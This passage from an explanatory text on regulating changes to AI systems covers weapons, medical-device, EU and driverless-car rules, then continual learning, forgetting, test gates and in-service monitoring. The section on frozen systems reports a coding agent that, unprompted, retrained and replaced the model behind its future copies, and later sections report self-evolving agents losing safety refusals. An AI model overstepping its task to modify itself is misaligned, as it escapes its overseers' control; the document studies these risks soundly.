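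A rule on re-evaluation must specify what counts as a change, who judges it, which tests to repeat, and whether the system may keep operating in the meantime. Regulators of weapons, medical devices and driverless cars have answered these questions quite differently.

### Weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and to some that need more help. Unarmed drones and cyber weapons are outside it. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before fielding. A modified version needs both approvals again if any of the following "substantially differ" from what the officials approved:

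- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments it will operate in
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that an adversary is likely to use

Some weapons are exempt from this senior review, such as a gun that defends a base against incoming drones while an operator supervises it. But commanders need approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond the exemption. Using the same gun to fire at people would require a senior review, even if its code were unchanged.

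Testing is a separate requirement, and it applies to exempt weapons too. After a weapon's initial operational test, any change must go through verification and testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". This is regression testing, though the directive doesn't use the term. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible, and it requires testers to look for new *operating states*, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can then order tests of each new or revised state. If the possible moves between states have changed, the whole system may need another operational test.

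Suppose the gun has five states: standby, search, track, await permission and fire. There are 5 × 4 = 20 conceivable direct moves between them. An update adds a sixth state, re-engage, which lets the gun go straight from one drone to the next in a swarm. This raises the number of conceivable moves to 30. Testers who examined only the new state might find that it works perfectly and miss that the gun can now fire on a second drone without passing through "await permission". A whole-system test is more likely to expose this.

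The method works less well for learned software. If engineers retrain the component that recognises drones, the gun keeps the same states and moves but may track different objects. The general duty to retest still applies, but a list of states does little to help testers choose the tests.

The directive also gives no threshold for "substantially". A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs senior approval, but only when a military service or a similar body asks. The department must document a finding that a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require it to document a finding that a modification is too small to need review, which is easier to get wrong. In 2022, ten years after the first version of the policy, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon's autonomous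 weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps no weapon had qualified, but nobody had yet seen how the process handles a modified one.

The directive requires testing to show, before the weapon is fielded, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. It also lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements, which are in another part of the directive.

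These rules may already have changed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation", and asked how the department would limit the risks (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would put some of the testing rules into law. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met the deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version whose contents are publicly established.

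### Medical devices: agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers get approval for some changes to a device before they make them. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without filing a new application. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* dates the final guidance on these plans to December 2024, and the current version is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

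Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* summarises the three parts of a predetermined change control plan: a description of the planned modifications; a protocol for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact.

Take an imaginary program that looks for bleeding in brain scans of adults and moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's list. Its maker expects hospitals to buy new scanners, so its plan might read as follows:

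- **Modifications.** The maker may retrain the program to work with up to two further models of scanner.
- **Protocol.** Two radiologists label each new scan, and the maker keeps the test scans apart from the training scans. A new version must find at least 90 per cent of bleeds on the new scanner and lose no more than one percentage point on the old ones. The maker releases it to three hospitals first and can restore the previous version within an hour.
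- **Impact assessment.** The program might get better on the new scanner at the expense of the old ones, or raise more false alarms and so delay other patients. The assessment explains how the protocol would detect each problem.

The maker retrains the program for a new scanner and tests it on 400 scans that show a bleed. The program finds 288 of the 300 bleeds from the old scanners but only 88 of the 100 from the new one. It therefore fails the protocol, despite finding 94 per cent of the bleeds overall, and the maker cannot release it under the plan. After more training, the program finds 96 of 100 bleeds in a fresh set of scans from the new scanner and does as well as before on the old ones. The maker can now release it without asking the FDA again.

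A careful plan would apply the 90 per cent threshold to the lower end of a confidence interval rather than to the raw score. A program that finds the bleed in 94 of 100 scans could plausibly have a true detection rate of 88 per cent. It has to find 96 before the lower end of the usual 95 per cent interval reaches 90.

Suppose a children's hospital wants to use the program. This is outside the plan, because the FDA authorised the program for adults and the plan covers only scanners. The maker must apply again with evidence from children, even if the software doesn't change. Letting the program clear scans without a radiologist reading them would also be outside the plan. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide when a modification still needs a new submission.

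The arrangement saves a lot of time when a manufacturer can predict what it will want to change. It also places more trust in the manufacturer, because the FDA reviews the test method once and the manufacturer then judges its own results against it. A plan is of little use for unforeseen problems, which are often the reason for urgent updates.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach but covers far more kinds of system. Each high-risk AI system must undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on the market, to check that it meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for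 which the system was assessed.

Under the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning after release, or to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

For example, a system might close a valve in a city's water supply when its sensors suggest contamination, and keep learning what clean water looks like. The provider documents that the alarm threshold will move each week between two stated limits, and that the system will adopt a new setting only if it catches at least 990 of 1,000 recorded contamination events. A weekly adjustment within those limits is predetermined. If learning pushes the threshold past a limit, the change is unforeseen, and it is substantial if it affects the required accuracy, for instance. If the operator adapts the system to look for leaks in the gas network,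 its purpose has changed, and the operator takes on the provider's legal duties.

For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including water supply, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. Unlike under the FDA's plans, the provider can therefore set its own limits for future learning, and no outside body has to approve them beforehand. The provider also has some influence over whether the rules apply, because the amending regulation that the European Union adopted in 2026 defines a safety function by the system's intended purpose, "as determined by the provider".

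These requirements are not yet binding. The 2026 amendment delayed the start of the high-risk rules for listed uses, such as critical infrastructure and employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. The rules for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws start on 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly, which gives their owners a reason to describe changes as minor.

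There is also no settled rule for how large a change must be to require a new evaluation. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but these were still in preparation in June 2026, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Only a few of its articles apply to some products with their own safety laws, including cars, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Vehicle law is therefore the main law governing driverless taxis in Europe.

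### Driverless cars under three sets of rules

California has the most detailed rules in force of the three compared here. On 28 April 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules that Inside Global Tech describes as stricter on permits, safety cases, reporting and enforcement. The United Kingdom passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 but is still writing much of the detail. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two instruments on automated driving in late June 2026, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

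| | California | United Kingdom | UN instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment | Type approval, then authorisation to drive without a human driver | Audited safety management, a safety case and several kinds of test |
| Wider conditions | Application to amend the permit's operational parameters | Authorisation is for stated locations and circumstances | National authorities apply the rules |
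| Reports from service | System failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking, collisions, mileage | Continuing in-use regulation, details to follow | Monitoring and reporting throughout the vehicles' life |
| Status in late 2026 | Final | Passenger-service permits in force, authorisation expected in the second half of 2027 | Adopted, national steps to follow |

California's permits resemble the staged licences of the 2016 proposal, and each step requires a set number of test miles. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles before moving to the next phase, and heavy lorries 500,000. A lorry therefore needs a million miles before its first deployment, half of them without a driver. Up to 400,000 of these miles may be driven elsewhere if the ODD was comparable and the company has equivalent safety data.

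Meeting these quotas gives a system experience but does not prove much about its safety. Even 50,000 miles without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about one in 17,000 miles, with 95 per cent confidence. The allowance for miles driven elsewhere raises the same problem as the robot's move to the rainy campus, since a lorry may meet fog or mountain roads more often in California than in Texas.

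A company that already has a deployment permit must file a separate application to change its operational parameters, using the form prescribed in the California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text Article 3.8*. The DMV can also narrow a permission by limiting fleet size, location, speed and weather conditions, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Robotaxi companies also need permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, under rules that the DMV's revision did not change.

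Britain intends to regulate automated vehicles throughout their working life. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes type approval for the vehicle's technical standards, then authorisation for safe and legal driving without a driver, then regulation in use. The government consulted on ten draft safety principles until 9 September 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* explains that they are meant to hold automated vehicles to at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. The law has allowed permits for automated passenger services since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. Much of the rest of the scheme still needs secondary legislation.

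The UN instruments rely less on pass marks. They require manufacturers to run an audited safety management system for the full life cycle and to show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible (UN News, 2026). Manufacturers must also combine virtual, track and road tests and set out a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). One of the two instruments is a global technical regulation, which takes effect in a country only when that country writes it into its own law (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

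The rules are least settled for software updates. California's amendment application concerns operational parameters, so a company that installs new software in the same cars on the same streets has less obvious reason to file one. An older UN regulation, No. 156, requires manufacturers to record software versions and check whether an update affects anything the type approval covered. If it does, they must go back to the approval authority. This works well for a brake controller with a specified stopping distance, but it is harder to apply to a driving system whose approval rests on a safety case, because almost any retraining could affect some claim in that case. In May 2026 the UN working group still had "system updates and thresholds" on a list of topics to address, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

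### Small changes that add up

Any rule with a threshold allows a series of changes that each stay below it. This can happen without bad faith, since separate teams can make reasonable small changes without consulting each other.

The robot's safety case shows how this happens. At 6 km/h, the robot stops within half the distance at which it detects adults. The university now raises the speed limit by 0.5 km/h each term to keep up with demand. It also lets the robot run a little later into dusk, which shortens the detection distance by 15 centimetres each term.

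| Term | Speed | Stopping distance | Detection distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 km/h | 1.50 m | 3.00 m | 1.50 m |
| 1 | 6.5 km/h | 1.72 m | 2.85 m | 1.13 m |
| 2 | 7 km/h | 1.94 m | 2.70 m | 0.76 m |
| 3 | 7.5 km/h | 2.19 m | 2.55 m | 0.36 m |
| 4 | 8 km/h | 2.44 m | 2.40 m | −0.04 m |

The robot's stopping margin shrinks by about 40 centimetres each term. A reviewer who compares the robot only with last term's version sees a slightly faster robot and a slightly later finishing time. After the fourth term, the robot can no longer stop in time to avoid a person it has just detected.

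Testers can catch gradual decline by comparing each version with the last one that went through a full evaluation. This also takes far fewer trials than comparing it with the version just before. Suppose the robot needs rescuing at 1 crossing in 100, each update raises that rate by 9 per cent, and only a rise of more than 10 per cent between consecutive versions triggers a review. After eight updates the rate has almost doubled (1.09⁸ = 1.99) without a review. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a single 9 per cent rise, testers would need about 200,000 crossings with each version, compared with about 2,300 to detect the doubling.

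Directive 3000.09 uses the right baseline, because it compares a modified weapon with what officials approved in the senior review. The FDA has long advised manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared, and a change control plan must assess the combined effect of all its planned modifications. The AI Act is less clear. It compares the system's purpose with the one originally assessed, but it defines a substantial modification as "a change", in the singular, and the Commission's guidelines will have to explain how to treat a series of small changes.

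Driving permits avoid part of the problem by setting absolute limits. If a permit allows 45 mph in dry weather, a series of small changes cannot extend that to 60 mph in the rain without an amendment. But these limits apply to where and how the car drives, and there is no equivalent limit on changes to its software.

Comparing a system with its approved baseline still depends on somebody adding up the changes, and some changes, such as drift in a system that learns in use, do not appear in any list of releases. A full evaluation every year, whatever has changed, is a crude safeguard, but it takes place even if nobody has recognised an important change.

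### Fixes that wait for approval

A review can also be so slow that it keeps vehicles with a known fault on the road. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 driverless taxis covers 250,000 miles a day, and a software fault causes one collision per million miles. If the regulator takes 60 days to approve the developer's fix, the fault will cause about 15 more collisions in that time.

Releasing the fix immediately also has a risk. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance that it causes one collision per 100,000 miles until the company notices after four days and restores the old version. That would mean ten collisions if the fix is harmful, or 0.3 on average. On these invented numbers, waiting is fifty times worse. If the company took 60 days to notice, the average would be 4.5 collisions, which is still fewer than the 15 from waiting but no longer negligible.

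The result is different for an update that only adds a feature, such as smoother parking. Delaying it causes no collisions, so even an average of 0.3 is a reason to review it first. A sensible rule would therefore treat safety fixes and new features differently, but that would give developers a reason to call features fixes, or to ship both in one release. The FDA has a useful test for telling them apart. It generally requires no new application for a software change that only restores a device to the specification it already cleared. A fix that makes the brain-scan program read a scanner's files correctly again would qualify, but an update that adds tumour recognition would not.

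Restricting the system is often faster than either course. If the taxis' fault appears only in rain, the company can keep them off wet roads today, because existing evidence supports driving on dry ones. The fix can then go through review while the fleet works on dry days, and passengers lose some journeys but face no extra danger. California's DMV can impose such a limit if the company does not. Restriction is less attractive when the system protects people. If a hospital switches off the program that finds brain bleeds, some patients wait longer for a radiologist, and a base that switches off its gun has one fewer defence against drones. In those cases, the regulator has to compare using the faulty system with having none.

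## Systems that keep learning after release

Rules on re-evaluation are hard to apply to a system that learns in use. The campus robot, for example, could handle kerbs differently on Friday than it did on Monday because of something that happened on Wednesday.

### Frozen, versioned and field-learning systems

A *frozen* model keeps the numerical weights it had when testers evaluated it. A *versioned* model also stays fixed in use, but the developer periodically retrains it on new data and releases the result, which testers can examine before release. A *field learner* changes while in use, without a new release.

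A system's behaviour can change after release even if its weights are frozen. Many software agents built on language models, for example, keep notes on past tasks and consult them in new ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) lists four parts of an agent that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow. A claim that an agent is frozen should cover all four, and somebody has to enforce the freeze. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes experiments in which a coding agent was doing routine maintenance work and, without being told to, retrained and replaced the model that powered future copies of itself.

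### Why a test is a snapshot

The formula for failure-free crossings shows why test results for a system that learns in the field "provide only a snapshot", as the Department of Defense puts it. Learning can change the failure probability during the run. Suppose a robot never fails in its first 2,900 crossings, then learns a behaviour that gives it a 3% chance of failing on each crossing. It would still have about a one in eighteen chance of completing the next 95 without a failure, and its record of 2,995 failure-free crossings would not show the change.

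In the department's example, a vehicle that got stuck on branches learned to avoid brown surfaces. This change is hard to detect because the vehicle still arrives, perhaps a little late. A tester might first notice longer routes or a more depleted battery. The next step is to run the current software and a stored copy from the last evaluation through the same recorded scenes, then look for what the scenes where their decisions differ have in common.

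Once a tester suspects that the software is reacting to colour, a small experiment with patches that differ only in colour is enough to check. If the old software avoids 2 per cent of brown patches and the new software avoids 30 per cent, an alarm set at three or more detours in 20 brown patches would detect the change 96 per cent of the time and go off falsely less than 1 per cent of the time.

The tester must then judge whether the adaptation is appropriate. This requires at least three measurements: how often the vehicle still gets stuck on branches, how often it avoids safe brown ground, and where it goes instead. Avoiding brown ground may be worthwhile in a forest but not on a leafy campus path.

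### Drift, forgetting and transfer

*Drift* is a gradual change in a system's inputs or performance after its evaluation. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a severe loss of old abilities caused by new learning. *Backward transfer* is the effect of later learning on performance on earlier tasks, and *forward transfer* is the effect of earlier learning on performance on later ones. Either effect can be positive or negative.

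Suppose a robot learns to cross roads (task A) and then to use lifts (task B).

| | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| After learning A | 95% | – |
| After learning B | 80% | 92% |

Suppose a robot scores 95 per cent on A and is then trained on lifts. Afterwards it scores 80 per cent on A and 92 per cent on lifts, so its final average is (80 + 92)/2 = 86 per cent. Its backward transfer, the change in its score on A, is 80 − 95 = −15 points. If a robot trained only on lifts reaches 90 per cent, forward transfer is 92 − 90 = +2 points.

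The average does not show this loss. A second robot that ends with 87 per cent on A and 85 per cent on B also averages 86, but it has lost only 8 points on roads, where mistakes are more dangerous. Testers can see the difference only if they retest the robots on the old task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, therefore recommends delayed tests on earlier tasks.

### Why rare situations go first

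A learner adjusts its weights to reduce its errors on the examples it is currently training on. An adjustment that helps it handle common examples can make it handle rare ones worse, and nothing corrects this until a rare example comes up again. Suppose an ambulance with its siren on appears at one in 5,000 of the robot's crossings. At 60 crossings a day, that is once every 83 days on average. If the robot rehearses on a random sample of 1,000 past crossings, the sample has an 82 per cent chance of containing no ambulance.

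The loss barely changes overall accuracy. If the robot's success rate with ambulances fell from 95 per cent to zero, its accuracy over all crossings would drop by about 0.02 of a percentage point. The stakes also don't affect what the system learns unless engineers build them into its training objective.

Some experiments suggest that systems that keep learning forget rare cases more than common ones. *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling* (2020) compared two common learning methods over three successive tasks, and both forgot classes with few examples more than classes with many. Forgetting is uneven even without a new task. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) found that networks repeatedly forget certain training examples and never forget others. These experiments measured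 how often the networks forgot, not how dangerous the mistakes were, so they are relevant to high-stakes situations only because those tend to be rare. Engineers can reserve places in the rehearsal data for rare situations, such as encounters with ambulances, but only if somebody has thought to list them.

### DARPA's lifelong-learning tests

DARPA, the US defence research agency, began its Lifelong Learning Machines programme in 2018. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New and colleagues, 2023) reports on five teams' systems, which worked in simulators of household robots, drones, road vehicles and open-world exploration, and in the strategy game StarCraft II. The evaluators alternated blocks of learning with blocks of testing, repeated this over many simulated lifetimes with the tasks in different orders, and used five measures.

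| Measure | What it compares | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | Later scores on a task with the score when first learned (difference) | 0 |
| Forward transfer | Score on an unlearned task after and before learning another (ratio) | 1 |
| Backward transfer | Score on a learned task after and before learning another (ratio) | 1 |
| Relative performance | The system with one trained on that task alone (ratio) | 1 |
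| Sample efficiency | Speed and level of learning with those of the single-task system (ratio) | 1 |

The systems were much better at using old knowledge than at keeping it. Of 18 configurations, 13 met the threshold for forward transfer and only 3 met the one for performance maintenance. The thresholds were strict, since any average forgetting counted as a failure. Ratios can also overstate the progress of a system that starts near zero. Going from 1 to 10 per cent is a tenfold gain, but the system still fails nine times out of ten. Scores near zero caused so many problems that the evaluators added an alternative formula, (a − b)/(a + b).

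The measures were more useful for choosing between designs. The household-robot team compared two methods, one of which learned about twice as efficiently but forgot far more, and gave priority to the one that forgot less. The driving team reduced a mechanism that protects old knowledge to a tenth of its original strength. Retention improved, apparently because the mechanism had been preserving half-learned skills, but sample efficiency fell by half.

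The evaluators also wanted to measure how quickly a system recovers a lost skill when the task returns. They gave up on this because some systems never recovered the skill and the scores were too noisy. An assessor should therefore not assume that a forgotten skill will come back with practice.

### Robots and agents since 2025

Large robot models with broad prior training forget less than the earlier systems, as long as they keep training on old tasks. The usual method, *experience replay*, mixes some old examples into the new training data. In the simulated tasks of *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), one large model with replay gained slightly on old tasks and another lost less than 3 points, while three smaller models lost between 13 and 25. Without replay, the large models lost between 56 and 76 points. A little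 retraining quickly restored the lost skills, but a developer has to notice the loss first, and the robot may need those skills before then.

*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on physical robot arms, with five tasks for one arm and five for two arms. Scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

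| Training | One arm, average | Two arms, average |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| One task after another | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

Under plain sequential training, the single-arm model averaged 99 on its first four tasks just after learning each one, but 18 by the end of training. Testing only the newest skill would not have revealed this drop, because the model still scored 85 on the fifth task. Replaying stored examples from earlier tasks prevented the drop, even when those examples made up only 2 per cent of the data. But when only one training batch in twenty came from the old examples, scores on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 21 points.

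Simulated tests can understate forgetting, according to Zhu and colleagues, because the tasks resemble one another and may overlap with the model's original training data. Some studies also calculate scaling factors from all the tasks beforehand, which gives the learner information about tasks it has not yet seen. This is a reason for caution about the results in *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026), whose method stores local corrections instead of altering shared weights. Across five simulated environments, 2.1 per cent of earlier tasks lost more than 5 points, compared with 34.7 per cent under a standard method. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) adds a useful check by scoring the model on tasks left out of the continual training, which shows whether it has kept its general ability.

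Software agents that keep learning can lose caution as well as skill. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent summarise its experience over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models whose weights stayed fixed while they built up a memory of harmless tasks. All seven became less safe. For household tasks, the share of harmful instructions that succeeded with Claude 4.5 Sonnet rose from 30.1 to 39.0 per cent.

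The content of the memories seems to be responsible, because when the experimenters replaced them with extra instructions of the same length, the models stayed close to their original safety levels. The memories describe how to complete tasks and contain no examples of when to refuse. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm but made the agents turn down harmless requests too. None of the agents returned to its starting level on its own. The experiments used older models and particular memory designs, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents, but they show that evaluating the model alone can miss a change in the agent.

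### Evaluating the learner

If a system's behaviour will change after release, testers can evaluate the process that changes it. Tate and colleagues suggest testing the system with learning switched off, to get a baseline, and then with it on. They also suggest checking how well the system works on unseen data after learning, how it changes as data accumulate, whether its outputs stay stable, and whether an observer can understand them.

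One way to test a learning rule is to run many copies of the robot through different simulated histories and check how each copy behaves afterwards. If 59 copies all end up acceptable, then by the usual formula we can be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of such histories produce a bad robot. The simulated histories have to resemble real ones, including those involving an adversary. Tate and colleagues warn that an adversary could "teach" a system bad habits while little is at stake and exploit them later. For example, students who jump in front of the campus robot every evening might teach it to stop for anyone who waves.

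Limits on learning narrow the range of outcomes. The university could let the robot adjust how long it waits at kerbs, from two to eight seconds, but not how it brakes. Testers can then try settings across that range. Limits on the weights of a large network are much less informative, because a small change in weights can produce a large change in behaviour.

The remaining safeguard is a *gate*, a protected set of tests that every update must pass before it takes effect. The robot trains a copy of itself overnight, the copy runs through the tests, and the robot keeps its old software if the copy fails. The gate needs a minimum score for each task as well as a minimum average. With a rule that no task may lose more than 2 points, the robot in the table would not get its lift update, even though it averages 86 per cent. Rare situations need enough tests of their own. For example, 300 simulated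 ambulances without a failure rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent. The learner must not be able to train on the tests or alter them.

Requiring each update to pass a test before it takes effect effectively turns a system that learns in use into a versioned system with very frequent releases. The system adapts somewhat more slowly, but each change again has a date and a test result.

### How often to recertify

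Tate and colleagues call for periodic recertification of learning systems but do not say how often. For gradual drift, the interval can come from the safety margin. Suppose the robot's licence requires 92 per cent accuracy, its last test gave 95, and the fastest-declining copies in trials lost half a point a month. If the test has a margin of error of one point and takes half a month, the next one should start after

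(95 − 92 − 1)/0.5 − 0.5 = 3.5 months.

The brown-surface habit came from a single incident, so a margin calculated from gradual drift offers little protection against it. For sudden changes, the university can balance the cost of testing against the cost of delay. Let a test cost c, let harmful changes arrive at a rate of λ per month, and let each one cost h per month until a test finds it. With an interval of T months, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average, so the monthly cost is c/T + λhT/2. This is lowest at

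T = √(2c/λh).

If a test costs £2,000 and a harmful change comes once every 20 months and costs £16,000 a month, the interval between tests, T, is about 2.2 months. Harm four times as costly would halve the interval. The formula assumes that the test finds every harmful change and that somebody can put a price on the harm. Where people might be injured, an authority may prefer to cap the average time a fault can go unnoticed. A cap of one month means testing every two months.

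Months are also a poor unit for the interval between evaluations when a system's pace of learning varies. A robot that learns from a whole fleet's crossings may change more in a week than one learning alone does in several months, so the interval could be counted in updates instead. The first interval should be short, because in the household experiments of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, most of the loss of safety came early. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

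### How a test set wears out

The more updates a gate screens, the more likely it is to let at least one harmful update through. If a harmful update has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the learner produces 20 such updates independently of one another, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes.

Choosing the best of many versions also inflates its score. If 100 versions that are all truly 90 per cent accurate are tested on the same 500 scenarios, and their errors are unrelated, the best will score about 93.4 per cent by chance. A developer who keeps that version and starts again from it will record steady progress even though true accuracy has not improved. Related versions make similar errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

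If the number of attempts is limited, a larger test can offset the added risk that a bad version passes by chance. To rule out a failure rate above 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, a single version needs 299 scenarios without a failure. To keep the overall risk of passing a version that exceeds that rate at 5 per cent over 20 attempts, each attempt must be tested at 99.75 per cent confidence, which takes 597 scenarios without a failure. This works only if the developers learn only that a version failed. If they also see which scenarios it failed, they can correct its behaviour in those scenarios without correcting the general weakness.

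The practical answer is to keep two sets of scenarios, one for everyday gates and a sealed one for recertification, and to replace scenarios in both as conditions change. This matters more as models become able to edit themselves. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) reports on *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by a team led by Jiajun Fan, in which a language model diagnosed its own failures on maths problems and changed its weights. It gained 6.6 points on 490 problems it had never seen, in a test the researchers had fixed in advance. A score on the problems the model used for its diagnosis would have been much weaker evidence.

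### Whether to freeze

Freezing the robots' software lets evidence about it accumulate. A thousand crossings without incident in March are still evidence about the software running in May, and an investigator can rerun that software after an accident. If twelve robots learn separately, the university soon has twelve different systems, and a clean record for one is weaker evidence about the others. Freezing also prevents the robots from learning bad habits from students.

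A robot that stops learning after release cannot adjust when its surroundings change, for example when electric scooters become common on campus. The Department of Defense considers it a risk not to use learning where it could help, because an enemy can exploit a system that always reacts the same way.

Versioned releases answer most of this objection. Scooters take months to spread, and a developer can retrain and test a model in weeks. Learning in the field is easier to justify when conditions change too fast for a new release, such as when an enemy jams a signal or a collision bends an axle. Even then, switching between settings that testers have already examined may be enough. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes a network of battery-powered sensors that chooses between three transmission powers as interference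 changes. The network adapts without human help, but only within the ODD.

Weyns and Andersson expect that people will eventually be unable to keep up with the changes complex systems need, and they sketch a system that would extend its own operational design domain. They call parts of the design speculative. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) warns that self-evolving agents may acquire capabilities beyond their original design scope, which a protected test set written in advance may not cover.

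For safety-critical use, the evidence favours freezing the safety functions between tested releases and letting less critical functions learn within limits. The campus robot could keep its braking and pedestrian detection fixed while it learns which routes are quickest. However, those routes may include more wet or dark crossings, where the robot fails more often even with the same braking software, so the limits on learning must also cover its choice of routes.

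## Monitoring in service and revising the safety case

A system's surroundings can change even while its software stays the same between releases. A cleaning contractor may change the floor polish, or operators may start to skip a slow safety step because nothing has ever gone wrong. Either can undermine a claim in the safety case. Operators therefore attach *safety performance indicators* to the claims. Each indicator is a quantity they measure in service, with a threshold that shows whether the claim still holds. A *dynamic assurance case* is one that its owners revise as these measurements arrive.

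### One claim, from assumption to action

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of lorries that drive themselves between logistics centres. Their ODD includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snow. If heavy snow starts, a lorry must recognise that it has left its ODD and stop safely. The safety case must therefore claim that the lorries recognise heavy snow, and Loba and colleagues suggest the rate of missed snowfalls as an indicator. They give no figures, so the numbers below are invented.

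| Step | The snowfall claim |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The lorries miss at most 5 per cent of heavy snowfalls (in tests they missed 4 of 200) |
| Indicator | Share of heavy snowfalls missed, according to roadside weather stations |
| Threshold | More than 5 missed in 100 |
| Observation | 9 missed in 100 during the first winter |
| Revised confidence | Down from 97 to 65 per cent |
| Action | Park the lorries whenever a station reports heavy snow, and look for the cause |

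The weather stations are essential, because a lorry that fails to notice snow cannot log its own mistake.

The confidence figures come from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every miss rate as equally likely. The tests alone give 97 per cent confidence that the true rate is at most 5 per cent, and adding the winter's results lowers this to 65 per cent. The winter's results alone would give 3 per cent. The right figure depends on how closely the tests resembled real snowfall. If the testers used a snow cannon on a closed track, the company should give the winter's results much more weight.

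The company next needs to find the root cause. Perhaps the stations counted sleet as heavy snow, in which case the lorries were right and the indicator needs correcting. Or perhaps seven of the nine misses happened at night, when falling flakes reflect the headlights. The company could then add a sensor or stop driving at night when snow is forecast. Either remedy changes the structure of the safety case. Stopping at night, for instance, requires a new claim that forecasts reach the lorries in time.

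If the company later wants its lorries to cross the Alps, their lowland record won't show how well they recognise alpine snow. The company can use the indicator to test that extension only once lorries are driving there, which is a reason to start with few of them.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A *lagging* indicator counts harm or failure after it has happened, such as collisions, which companies often have to report anyway. A *leading* indicator measures something that tends to come before harm. For the lorries, missed snowfalls are a leading indicator and crashes in snow are a lagging one. If the fleet has one such crash every ten years, the crash count probably won't show how safe the lorries are this winter.

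*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the whole life cycle of robots and similar machines, gives a hypothetical example. After an update to its camera's firmware, a robot still completes 96 per cent of its tasks, but its slowest responses now take 128 milliseconds, up from 72 and above the limit of 100. The operator should restrict the robot's movement and restore the old firmware, without waiting for a collision or a fall in the success rate.

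Leading indicators give earlier warning than lagging ones, but they are weaker evidence of risk. For example, a robot's late response causes harm only if something is in the way, and the robot can become more dangerous while its response times stay the same. Operators also need lagging indicators to check that the leading ones are related to harm.

### A barrier on the runway

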